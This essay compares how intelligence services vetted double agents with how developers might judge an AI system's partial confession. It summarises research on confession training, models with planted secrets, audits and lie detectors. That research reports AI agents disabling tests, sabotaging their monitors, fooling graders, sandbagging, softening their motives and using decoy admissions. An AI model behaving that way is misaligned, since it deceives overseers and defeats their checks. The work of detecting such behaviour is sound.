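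*The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 research review by a committee of the US National Academies, concluded that polygraphs can distinguish lies from truth about a specific incident at rates well above chance but well below perfection, at least among people not trained to beat the test. The committee considered them too inaccurate to rely on for screening government employees. In its hypothetical example of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, a test set to catch eight of the spies also fails about 1,600 innocent people, while a test set to fail only about 40 innocent people lets eight of the spies pass.

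Those numbers are so bad partly because spies are rare among employees. False volunteers may be much more common. Suppose that 20% of volunteers are dangles, and that the test again catches 80% of them and wrongly fails 16% of genuine volunteers. A volunteer who fails is then 56% likely to be a dangle, and one who passes is about 6% likely to be one, so the test would be useful. But if the opposing service trains its dangles so that only 40% of them fail, a volunteer who passes is still 15% likely to be a dangle, not much below the original 20%.

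Later research has not settled how accurate the polygraph is. The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, estimated its accuracy at about 87% in a 2011 survey of studies, excluding inconclusive results. In 2019 the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar found that the quality of the research had hardly improved since 2003 and that the committee's conclusions still stood. Field studies often use confessions to establish who was lying, which is a persistent problem because investigators tend to press people who have failed the test. A guilty person who passes usually never confesses, so the error is left out of the study's results.

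Ames passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, while he was working for Moscow. In the first, he reacted slightly when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had approached him. He said he was worried that one might because he was about to be posted to Rome, and the examiner accepted this. He later said that the KGB's advice was to get a good night's sleep, be friendly to the examiner and stay calm. But suspicious results in late 1995 helped start the investigation of Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who was spying for Russia. The polygraph can therefore provide a lead, but an inquiry should never end because someone passed.

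### Testing for an omission

An examiner can at least ask a source directly whether he is hiding a contact with another service. Officers can also test for omissions. They choose facts that they have learned elsewhere and that someone in his position must know, keep quiet about them, and see whether he volunteers them.

Suppose a source knows the names of 50 agents and conceals five, and the service questioning him has independently identified four of the 50. If he chose the five at random, there is a 35% chance that at least one of those four is among them. But a controlled source's omissions are not random, because his own service will conceal the agents it most wants to protect and will try to give up any it thinks the other side has already found. A genuine source may also forget a name, so a missing name is a reason to ask more questions, not proof of control.

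Zhomov's list of lost agents would have passed this test easily, because he left out the mole, whom the CIA had not identified. The "no exit" test avoided this problem, because the CIA could offer him a way out of the country without knowing what he was hiding.

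## What exposed the large double-agent deceptions of Cuba, East Germany and the Soviet Union?

A defector exposed the Cuban double agents, and the fall of the East German state exposed the East German ones. In the Soviet case, some CIA officers already knew or suspected that the KGB controlled their sources. But an official inquiry found only after Aldrich Ames's arrest that these officers had passed on the sources' reports without a warning.

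Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, put the number of false recruits in the three countries at nearly 100. He accused the agency of "recruiting double agents on an industrial scale" in his 2016 intelligence journal article, "Doubles Troubles". The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* summarises the article.

### Cuba

On 6 June 1987 Major Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer serving in Czechoslovakia, drove an embassy car to Vienna and gave himself up to American diplomats. He told the CIA that nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 was a double agent, according to Anderson and Van Atta's *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War* and an earlier newspaper column. He had supervised double agents for about a dozen years. Brian Latell, a retired CIA analyst who interviewed him in 2007,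 puts their number at four dozen, according to MercoPress' *Fidel Castro an unchallenged master-spy, admits veteran CIA analyst in a book* (2012).

Not everyone believed Aspillaga. A *Miami Herald* report, which the CIA filed with Anderson and Van Atta's columns, quotes a former American counterintelligence official who thought Aspillaga sounded "more like a cop" than a senior intelligence officer. The official compared him to Anatoliy Golitsyn, the defector who had seen Soviet moles everywhere. But Aspillaga gave names and dates, which the CIA could compare with its own files.

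Cuba then confirmed much of his story. From 6 July its state television broadcast a series on the CIA, with film of Americans picking up packages in the woods outside Havana, who were apparently unaware of the camera. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, ‘Double Agents’ Claim*, ten self-declared double agents showed reporters radios hidden in a briefcase, a picnic basket and two toolboxes, which they said the CIA had given them. One said he had won a CIA medal. The Washington Free Beacon reports that Cuban television revealed 27 double agents.

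The ten gave conflicting reasons for coming forward. Time offered a better explanation: Aspillaga had already exposed them, so Fidel Castro lost little by using them for propaganda. The ten also accused the CIA of spreading dengue fever, but their only evidence was that their American contacts had asked about health conditions in Cuba. The film and equipment are much better evidence than the agents' word.

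At least some of the Cuban agents had passed the CIA's polygraph tests. Scott Carmichael, a retired Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) investigator, wrote that "agent after agent defeated CIA polygraph examinations". *Ignoring Science After Cuban Spy Ana Belen Montes Beat the Polygraph* (2016), a post on a website that campaigns against the test, quotes him and names one of these agents as Nicolas Sirgado, an officer in Cuba's Interior Ministry. Cuba also taught Ana Montes to beat a polygraph before she joined the DIA as a Cuban spy in 1985. Even if training cut each agent's chance of failing to 40%, ten trained agents would all pass less than 1% of the time. A long run of passes would therefore suggest either that the training worked better than that or that examiners excused bad results.

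Accounts differ on whether most of the agents had ever been loyal to the CIA. According to the CIA's *Castros Secrets*, a review that calls Latell's book "uneven", Cuba discovered and turned more than four dozen of the agency's spies and dangled others. But all ten agents at the press conference claimed to have worked for Cuban intelligence before they met the CIA. The difference affects how to judge the polygraph tests, because a man whom Cuba turned later might have passed his first one honestly, and only repeated testing could have caught him.

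The CIA also began with too little suspicion. Latell told an audience that the agency had "grossly underestimated the Cubans" and never imagined that so small a country could run a world-class service. Because Cuba controlled nearly all of the CIA's Cuban agents, the CIA could not check one against another. The Abwehr had the same problem with its agents in wartime Britain.

### East Germany

Markus Wolf ran the foreign intelligence arm of the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, for decades. He wrote in his memoirs that by the late 1980s the Stasi knew that every CIA agent in East Germany had either become a double agent or worked for the Stasi from the start. He said they were all delivering information and disinformation that the Stasi had selected.

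Two former Stasi officers, Klaus Eichner and Andreas Dobbert, claimed only that the Stasi could detect every CIA operation on East German soil. Detecting a spy didn't mean controlling what he reported, since the Stasi could simply arrest him. They also admitted that the Stasi had never managed to place an agent inside the CIA. It therefore had no list of the CIA's agents and couldn't know whether it had missed any.

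The American admissions are more convincing, because nobody gains by confessing to such a failure. The Washington Free Beacon quotes Robert Gates, a former CIA director, as saying that double agents in Cuba and East Germany had "duped" the agency. Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director, said the problem had lasted more than 20 years.

While the Stasi was running false spies, it was also jailing many genuine ones. *Im Fadenkreuz der Stasi* (Maddrell, 2013) counts 1,382 proceedings against people suspected of spying for Western services or helping those who did. The count comes from monthly reports that Stasi investigators wrote between October 1955 and October 1989, which a 1991 law helped to open. It is rough because the reports left out some cases from the 1950s and included couriers, partners who merely knew about the spying, and suspects against whom there was no clear proof. Maddrell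 considers the reports largely reliable because they went to the minister and the KGB, not to a court, and recorded when the evidence fell short. Most of the people in them had really worked for Western intelligence.

Appelius's *Confidential* describes both kinds. In 1959 August Stützer, a young refugee in West Germany, passed an American polygraph test and went back to recruit his brother Hugo, a conscript in the East German army. Hugo spied until the Stasi arrested him in August 1960, and a court sentenced him to twelve years in prison. The Stasi had caught another agent who was sending his own reports to a mail drop that the Americans ran under August Stützer's real name.

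In the same period Walter Schreck, who recruited East Germans for the CIA from his flat in Frankfurt, was trying to recruit Herbert Neuen, an East Berliner who had been working for the Stasi for years. In the autumn of 1959 Schreck brought a CIA officer to meet Neuen in a Düsseldorf restaurant and told Neuen the Americans had already opened an account for him with 1,600 marks in it.

Wolf's claim fits the later decades better. Maddrell found that the number of spying cases had fallen considerably by the 1970s. But a Stasi report on 1976 and 1977 lists investigations of nine agents whom American and West German services had recruited and sent into East Germany, though it does not say how many worked for the Americans. Fischer's statement that from 1961 to 1989 the CIA knew "no more and no less than what Wolf wanted it to know" is therefore probably too strong. The Stasi's files can't settle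 the matter because they cover only the spies it found.

### The Soviet doubles after 1985

Besides betraying the CIA's agents, Ames told the KGB how the agency checked them. According to Time's *For Your Disinformation*, Moscow then ran at least half a dozen double agents against the CIA, not counting any it already had, who passed on a mix of real and false secrets. The best known was Aleksandr Zhomov, who gave the CIA a false explanation for the loss of its agents.

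After Ames's arrest in February 1994, a team of analysts and operations officers spent about a year and a half assessing the damage. The CIA's *Meeting on Support to the Ames Damage Assessment* (1995), a declassified memorandum, describes how they worked:

1. They asked the DIA and the armed services which of the CIA's most sensitive reports since January 1985 had greatly affected weapons purchases, policy or military doctrine. These were known as "Blue Border" reports.
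2. They went through the case files and reports of every source Ames had compromised, looking for signs that someone had adulterated the information after he betrayed them.
3. They worked with the people who had used the reports to find out what difference the information had made.

The team had an advantage over the officers who had run these agents. Once it knew when Ames had betrayed a source, it could ask why the KGB had left a known spy free to keep reporting. But its method depended partly on readers' memories, and someone at the meeting pointed out that a report could be hard to recognise from its title.

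### Reports without a warning

The inquiry found a second failure, which was largely the CIA's own. The agency's rules let it distribute information from a double agent if the report made clear that the source was questionable. The CIA's director, John Deutch, disclosed in December 1995 that 35 reports from known double agents and 60 from suspected ones had gone out without a proper warning, according to Risen's *Spy’s Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies*. Deutch said three of the 95 had gone to the president, although Arlen Specter, the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, had earlier said 11.

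One officer sent out 16 reports without mentioning that they came from double agents. According to Time, he justified this by saying that the feed material was still accurate and valuable. He may have been right about most of it, but nobody at the CIA could be sure of having separated the true parts from the false. Readers who did not know the source could not allow for possible falsehoods or ask why the KGB wanted them to know the parts that were true.

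Specter said the reports had exaggerated Soviet military strength and might have cost billions of dollars in unnecessary weapons. Intelligence officials replied that the Pentagon would never buy a weapon on the word of one Russian spy. Deutch's view was closer to that of the officials. He said the effect on weapons programmes ranged from negligible to "measurable, but only on the margin", and the team found no major case in which the Soviets had manoeuvred arms negotiators into a concession.

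The KGB's motive is also unclear. Powers points out in *Of Knowing and Not Knowing* that exaggerating Soviet strength would have hurt the Soviet Union in the late 1980s, because the arms race was helping to bankrupt it. He suggests that the KGB may have been trying to undermine Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to end the confrontation, but offers no direct evidence.

The CIA's inspector general held 12 people responsible for the unlabelled reports. They included three former directors, who protested that nobody had told them about the problem. Deutch (1995), in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, announced that all but one of the 12 had retired. He reprimanded the one who remained, and barred two others, whom he would have dismissed had they not retired, from future employment. Four more received reprimands or warnings, and he took no action against the other five.

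He also changed how the CIA checked and described its sources. Analysts and counterintelligence officers would help validate agents from the start of each case. The National Intelligence Council, which is separate from the directorate that runs agents, would manage a new review to tell readers more about sensitive sources. Officers would earn rewards more for the quality of their recruits than for the number. These reforms addressed the right problems but did not prevent the failure at Khost in 2009.

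### Why did officers keep believing their sources?

An officer who gets credit for each recruit has a reason not to prove that one is false. Deutch's change to the rewards implies that he thought the number of recruits had counted for too much. Fischer also blamed careerism, as well as the agency's reliance on volunteers, which he attributed to its lack of success in recruiting Soviets directly.

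Admitting that the sources were false would also have exposed a larger disaster, the loss of the CIA's best Soviet agents in 1985 and 1986. Powers argues that the president would have asked why if the secret reports had suddenly stopped, so the agency kept sending reports from suspect sources to hide the loss. He concedes that there was no proof that would stand up in court. The officer who defended his 16 reports suggests a less sinister explanation, that some people thought the information was too good to waste. Officers could have had both motives, and each was a reason to leave out the warning.

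The CIA had a similar reason to keep quiet about Cuba. Anderson and Van Atta contrast its treatment of Aspillaga with that of Rafael del Pino, a Cuban general who had defected nine days before him. Del Pino spoke publicly and at length about Cuba's losses in Angola, while Aspillaga at first answered questions only on a US government radio station. Anderson and Van Atta thought publicising Aspillaga would lend credibility to his more embarrassing news about the CIA's agents.

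Officials who read intelligence could also favour particular sources. In 1993 a CIA report on Russian anti-aircraft weapons carried a clear warning about its source. According to Time, Air Force officials cut the warning from the summary they sent to Deutch, then a senior Pentagon official, because the report helped them argue for their $73 billion F-22 fighter.

### Which doubles are missing from the count?

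Fischer's total is hard to check. If four dozen of the false recruits were Cuban and about half a dozen were Soviet, most of the remaining 40 or so must have been East German. Fischer was also involved in the dispute himself. He sued the CIA in 1996, claiming that it had mistreated him for criticising its handling of the Ames case.

Fischer's judgement in one prominent case looks wrong. The blog post *Well that was fast…* (Chris Intel Corner, 2016) quotes his belief that Adolf Tolkachev, the radar engineer who had to approach the CIA seven times, was a double agent. Fischer compared him with an agent code-named EASTBOUND, who also sold information about Soviet radar and whom Soviet and East German sources have confirmed as a double. But a genuine engineer could have offered the same kind of secrets, and the value of Tolkachev's documents and his execution both count against Fischer's view.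 The National Security Archive responded to Fischer's article by publishing transcripts of the Soviet leadership discussing the case. Removing Tolkachev would make little difference to Fischer's total, though.

The larger uncertainty is about deceptions that nobody has discovered. If Aspillaga had stayed in Czechoslovakia, Fischer's count might have been only about half as large. The East German files are open because the state collapsed. The Cuban government has not collapsed, and Russia has never opened its intelligence archives in the same way. The known cases may also make testing look worse than it is. A dangle caught by a test in his first month never grows into a large deception, so nearly all the famous cases are ones in which testing failed. Nobody can correct for this without knowing how many doubles the CIA turned away early and how many it never found.

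## Which of these practices can be used to judge an AI system's partial confession?

Most of these practices can be adapted to AI systems, though none can yet show that a confession is complete. When an AI system admits to a real but minor fault, its developers must decide whether it is withholding something worse. Checking the admission against independent records works best. Asking what was lost by making the admission helped to clear the KGB defector Yuri Nosenko, but it is of little use here because nobody knows what an AI system stands to lose.

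Suppose a company employs an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to run commands and edit files. After a job, the agent admits that it switched off a test its code kept failing, and the logs confirm this. That confirmation doesn't show whether the agent also weakened a security check. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, imagine a worse case, in which a coding agent puts a bug in the code that monitors it. The bug looks like sabotage, but the agent may only have been confused, and the two explanations call for different remedies.

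### Training models to confess

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, taught GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to own up to simple mistakes, and then tested whether it would own up to secret aims:

1. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two short conversations from each, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. In both, the user asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations.
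2. They gave the trained model a job to do for a user, along with a second objective and strict orders to keep it secret. In one task it planned a day trip while sharing the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address.
3. They questioned the model afterwards, and also questioned it after runs in which it had no secret objective.

The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret, while the trained version nearly always admitted it. The trained version scored 0.98 and the original scored 0 on a measure that reaches 1 when questioning reveals every hidden objective and raises no false alarms.

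It was harder to get the model to reveal what the secret was. The researchers divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it appeared in at least half of ten interrogations. They recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, so a model that truthfully admitted to a secret sometimes left out most of it. These omissions may not have been deliberate, because the wording and order of the questions also affected the results. Interrogations that began with a multiple-choice question worked best, and more open-ended questions led to more denials.

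The secret objectives were written instructions, so the results may not apply to aims a model picks up in training. Confession training also made the model less obedient in general. When a user contradicted the operator's instructions, the model followed the operator 61% of the time, down from 72%. This may partly explain why it disobeyed the order to keep quiet. It still carried out the secret objectives about as often as it did before the training.

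OpenAI has tried making confession part of a model's main training. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that the model first answers the user, then writes a separate report on whether it followed each instruction. They reward the report only for honesty, and the model keeps its reward from the main task even if it cheated to get it. They expect this to work because an honest admission is easier to produce than a convincing lie, and easier for a grader to check.

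Researchers tested confession training with a deliberately weak grader. The model had to write sentences with an exact number of words, and it learned to fool the grader by printing a false word count after each one. As training went on, the grader got worse at spotting these failures. The same grader also judged the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

In another test, full confessions became rarer after training. The test warned the model that it would not be put into use if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. Barak and colleagues read the cases where it did not fully confess and found that most were borderline. The model admitted to submitting wrong answers but left out the more serious fact that it was trying to stay under the limit.

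### Admitting the act and softening the motive

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored the two separately in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. They gave each model a professional role and a private work log of something it had supposedly done wrong. In one script, a software engineer had intentionally left backdoors in a client's code, and the client asked why hackers had got into his website. One version of a model took "full responsibility" but said it had "inadvertently introduced backdoors".

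A stronger AI model then judged whether each answer admitted the act, whether it softened or left out the motive, and whether it contained a material falsehood. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Admits the act | Softens or omits the motive | Contains a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.9% | 75.8% | 58.4% |
| Trained to get high scores | 87.2% | 61.7% | 4.4% |
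| Trained to get high scores, with general safety training | 91.8% | 34.4% | 0.9% |
| Trained against a monitor that learns alongside it | 93.1% | 10.1% | 3.6% |

The second version would have scored almost as high for honesty as the last on a test that counted only admissions. Yet its percentages for admitting the act and for softening the motive add up to 148.9, so at least 48.9% of its answers must have contained both.

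The model may not have planned any of this. The program that scored its answers could read the private log but could still rate an apologetic half-truth as candid, and training reinforced whatever scored well. After the same kind of training, two smaller models admitted the act at most 4% of the time.

The way researchers score confessions can hide the fact that some are partial. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses a good question, which covers omitted facts as well as false statements, but it scores every kind of admission in a single category. A model that admitted a small inaccuracy and kept quiet about a large omission would count as having confessed.

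### Auditing models with planted secrets

Researchers also plant a secret in a model to see whether an auditor can find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country, then trained it not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each version and could then submit ten guesses.

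The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another AI model to write many different openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the target's internal activity did less well overall.

Results varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the secret. The best tool reached 86.6% on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but it barely helped with models that had learned from examples and then had the tougher of two kinds of training against confessing.

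A clean audit is therefore weak evidence. If developers began with a 20% suspicion and the best tool found nothing, their suspicion would fall only to about 10%, even if the audit never raised a false alarm.

### Has a model ever chosen a decoy?

No published experiment appears to show a model deciding for itself to admit a small fault in order to hide a larger one. Li, Phuong and Tan came closest, but they gave the model its decoy, an innocent second objective it could mention if it let slip that it had a hidden one. The version of GPT-4.1 trained to confess used the decoy in only 10% to 32% of interrogations, and in three of the four tasks it revealed as much of the truth as it had without a decoy.

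Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model without this training, used a decoy much more readily. When the researchers made it begin its answer with words such as "My secret objective is", it revealed every detail if it had no decoy. If it had one, it mentioned the decoy in at least 97% of interrogations, and the share of true details fell by 40% to 48% in three tasks. It often invented details early on, then told the truth in its last answer. So a model can use a cover story it is given, but this doesn't show that it can devise one.

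*Trilemma* (2026) also offers suggestive evidence from AI agents that acted for an employee and sometimes gave away private information. In about 5 of 38 cases, the agent played this down in its report to the employee. One agent reported "private reason protected" minutes after describing its wording, in its reasoning, as "arguably revealing dislike".

The second comes from tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to Semafor, Anthropic's Claude Mythos wrote malicious code, used fake accounts to urge a developer to accept it, and then told people it was an innocent mistake. The institute was testing the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so the excuse may have been part of the attack rather than an attempt to protect itself. But the institute called this activity against real people unsanctioned.

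To show that a model had confessed to a lesser fault as a decoy, an experimenter would have to establish that it knew about the more serious fault and chose what to admit based on what investigators could see. One way would be to tell some copies of a model that the logs cover a certain kind of action and tell other copies that the logs don't. If each copy confessed mainly to what it believed was visible, that would be good evidence that the confessions were calculated. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, write that no existing test model reliably evades audits strategically.

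An admission may also seem incomplete simply because the model doesn't hold the belief it appears to be hiding. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to claim the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They reviewed seven families of test models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Many such models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an old model that describes itself unreliably. A ranking they cite puts it below a newer model with about a thirty-fifth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

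Poor self-knowledge can also produce false confessions. When Prasanna and colleagues pressed an ordinary Llama model to name its hidden goal, the model sometimes invented one, such as keeping users engaged.

Sometimes an agent has nowhere to put an admission. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) looks at agents whose stored memory conflicted with their written procedures. In 887 runs the agent settled the conflict by calling a tool, and in 876 of those the call was its entire output. An investigator who took this silence for concealment would repeat Bagley's mistake of blaming Nosenko for faults in the transcript.

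### Collateral: logs, reasoning and internal activity

For an AI agent, the best collateral is a log of what it did. Li, Liu and colleagues gave question-answering agents a forbidden tool that returned the correct answer, and required them to state their sources. One agent had to say whether two universities were in the same country. It searched for both, used the forbidden tool as well, and cited only the searches. The citations were genuine and supported its answer, so checking them would not have exposed the omission, which was visible only in the log.

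Developers need logs that cover everything the agent can access and that the agent cannot alter. Even these logs record only what the agent did, so developers often look for its motives in the reasoning it writes before it answers.

Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 13 models that they had trained to hold a hidden belief and deny it. The detector that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That score overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had deliberately built models whose reasoning revealed the belief. The other three detectors used activity inside the model or the probabilities it gave to possible answers. They scored between 0.50 and 0.65, although they had scored 0.81 to 0.85 when the underlying models were simply told to lie.

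Reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. The reasoning is also not an independent source, since the same model writes both it and the confession. Agreement between the two is a little like two agents of one service vouching for each other, though a contradiction is useful.

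### Planted tests

The counterpart of a barium meal is a staged temptation, in which developers give the model a chance to misbehave where they can see everything it does, and then ask it what it did. Because they know the full answer, they can directly check its account for omissions, which is very hard with a human source. They can also repeat the test thousands of times.

The model may recognise the test, however, and behave better than it otherwise would. In audits described on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic chose its main examples from runs where the model did not say it was being tested, but it concedes that this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness. OpenAI similarly warns that a lack of failures in its tests of GPT-6 Astra does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

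A good test must therefore look like ordinary work, and the developers must not train the model on it afterwards, or the model may learn only to pass the test. Staged tests also cover only the kinds of misconduct that somebody has thought of. Barak and colleagues see the same gap in confessions, since a model might answer every question honestly and never mention something they did not know to ask about.

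### Cost accounting

When Nosenko showed the Americans where the microphones were, the KGB lost working microphones. An AI system loses nothing obviously equivalent when it admits something. OpenAI's method is designed to let the model keep its reward for cheating after it confesses. This makes honesty easier to teach, but nobody can then treat a confession as a sacrifice, and its value as evidence depends entirely on whether the training worked.

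Researchers can test an AI system's admission by seeing whether it will also pay compensation. *From Apology to Action* (2026) reports on a game in which AI agents could cooperate with or exploit each other, then apologise. When they could also pay compensation, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini paid only after they alone had exploited the other player. When both players had refused to cooperate, these three still apologised but paid nothing, so only the payments distinguished the two situations.

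Losing points in a game probably doesn't matter to a model the way losing a good agent mattered to the KGB. Retraining or withdrawal from use might be a real loss to a model with lasting aims, but not to one without them. A developer who tried to make confession a sacrifice, for instance by punishing the model for whatever it admitted, would also give it a reason to admit less.

### Prediction

Heuer advised writing down in advance what should happen if a theory is true. This works better with a model than it did with Nosenko, because developers can keep producing new evidence. Suppose an agent says it gave wrong answers only because the instructions confused it. If that is true, clearer instructions should fix the errors, and removing any penalty for high scores should make no difference. The developers can write down both predictions, then run many copies of the agent under each condition.

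Cooney and colleagues used this kind of check to confirm that their models held a hidden belief. They had trained some models to believe that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's sex. If the belief was real, it should have affected tasks unrelated to the training. One of these models used feminine endings for the speaker when it translated a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. The check is useful because it doesn't rely on what the model says about itself.

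A failed prediction can be misleading, though. The same model may give different answers to the same question, so a change between conditions may be chance unless the developers run enough copies. They must also decide what to do with rare answers. Li, Phuong and Tan discarded any detail that came up in fewer than half of their interrogations, which keeps out inventions. But if a model is hiding something and reveals it in only one interrogation in ten, that interrogation may be the most important. Developers could treat the rare answer as a lead and check it against the logs.

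### "No exit" offers

The CIA's offer to bring Zhomov out of the Soviet Union removed his excuse for not answering hard questions. If a model says that an operator's instructions forbid it to discuss something, developers can likewise remove that excuse by withdrawing the instructions and asking again. A second refusal would show that the instructions were not the only reason, but not that the model has a secret, because training may have made refusal a habit.

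Prasanna and colleagues propose a more ambitious version called the Distillation Double Bind. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Suppose the teacher is clever enough to hide bad aims and the student is not. If the student picks up those aims, the developers may find them by auditing it. Otherwise, the developers have a more capable model they can still trust. The scheme fails only if the student picks up both the bad aims and enough skill to hide them.

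The double bind is still only an argument, because its two halves were tested separately and with stand-ins. The test of the second half used a liking for owls, wolves or elephants in place of bad aims. A student with nothing to confess would not clear the teacher, since a guilty teacher could produce the same result as an innocent one.

### Defectors

The student is also the closest equivalent to a defector, since it may have picked up the teacher's secret without learning to hide it. Prasanna and colleagues tested this using 14 of the secret-keeping models from AuditBench as teachers. They trained students on the teachers' replies to ordinary questions, then asked both groups about themselves in three ways, from a neutral setting to a direct question about hidden goals. The teachers disclosed their secrets 4%, 7% and 22% of the time, compared with 16%, 40% and 65% for the students.

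The students apparently picked up secrets that the training text did not show. One teacher became peppier as a conversation went on. Its student saw only single replies, which cannot show an increase, yet it described the habit in more than 80% of its answers to the direct question. The researchers also trained a student on a teacher that had no secret, to check whether distillation created false confessions. For 12 of the 14 secrets, this student falsely confessed at most 1.5% of the time. For the other two, the rate reached 16.5%, mostly because the direct question led the model to invent a goal.

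Some students confessed less as their training continued, perhaps because they learned the secret before they learned to hide it. Developers should therefore question a student at several stages of training. The method worked much less well when the student and teacher came from different base models. It also worked less well on teachers given the tougher training against confessing, who seem to have lost much of their awareness of their own behaviour. None of the teachers needed cunning to keep its secret, so the results may not carry over to one that did.

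*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes another kind of defector, an "honest persona" that reports on the main model. Developers train it as a small add-on and switch it off while the main model works, so they can make it as suspicious as they like without affecting ordinary performance. But a very suspicious persona could repeat Golitsyn's error of finding moles everywhere. Developers would first have to test it on models that haven't misbehaved to learn how often it raises false alarms.

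Several student models trained from the same teacher model, or several sessions with one persona, do not count as independent sources, because they all draw on the same model.

### Estimating what is missing

Developers who have both logs and a confession can estimate how many violations appear in neither. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark.

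Suppose the logs confirm 30 violations and the model confesses to 24, of which 12 are also in the logs:

1. The logs contain 12 of the 24 violations in the confession, so they seem to catch about half of all violations.
2. If 30 is about half, the total is about 60. The general formula is 30 × 24 ÷ 12.
3. The logs and the confession together reveal 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different violations.
4. That leaves about 18 that neither has revealed.

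With numbers this small, random error alone means the true total could be anywhere from the low 40s to the mid-70s. The larger problem is that the method assumes the two lists are independent, meaning the model is no more likely to confess to a violation that is in the logs than to one that isn't.

A model that confesses to what it thinks its developers already know breaks this assumption and makes the estimate too low. In the example, the model confessed to 12 of the 30 logged violations, or 40%. The estimate assumes that it also confessed to 40% of the unlogged violations, so the 12 it confessed to imply a total of 30. If it confessed to only 10% of them, there were 120, and 108 remain hidden instead of 18, but the developers would see the same figures in both cases.

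The estimate can also be too high. If four of the confessions that the logs do not confirm were false, the total would fall to 50 and the number still hidden to 12. The calculation leaves out any kind of violation that the logs cannot record and no question covers.

Developers could test for the most dangerous error by keeping a second log without telling the model. If the model confesses to 40% of the violations in the disclosed log but 10% of those found only in the secret one, developers should not trust the estimate of 60. The gap would also be some evidence that the model was choosing what to admit.

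### How far does the comparison with spies hold?

Developers have advantages the CIA lacked with Nosenko. His interrogators could question only one man, and he remembered every earlier session. Developers can restart a model from the same saved state and ask it a question in a thousand ways, and no copy has access to the others' answers. They can also examine the model's internals, although the detectors that do this are still not much better than guessing on models trained to lie.

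But it makes sense to ask what a double agent is protecting because his employer has a purpose, and a model may have no comparable purpose. In Prasanna and colleagues' experiment, the same teacher models admitted their secrets 4% or 22% of the time depending on how the researchers asked. Such a model may have no settled policy of concealment for investigators to discover, only a tendency that changes with the wording of the question.

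Cooney and colleagues argue that the most dangerous kinds of misalignment may require a model to be aware of its aim in many different situations, because it could not otherwise carry out a consistent plan without getting caught. Such a model would resemble a spy much more than today's test models do, so the comparison is still worth taking seriously. The researchers also warn that even a completely honest model could have a harmful aim that it isn't aware enough of to report. No confession would reveal that aim, so developers would have to find it in the model's behavior.
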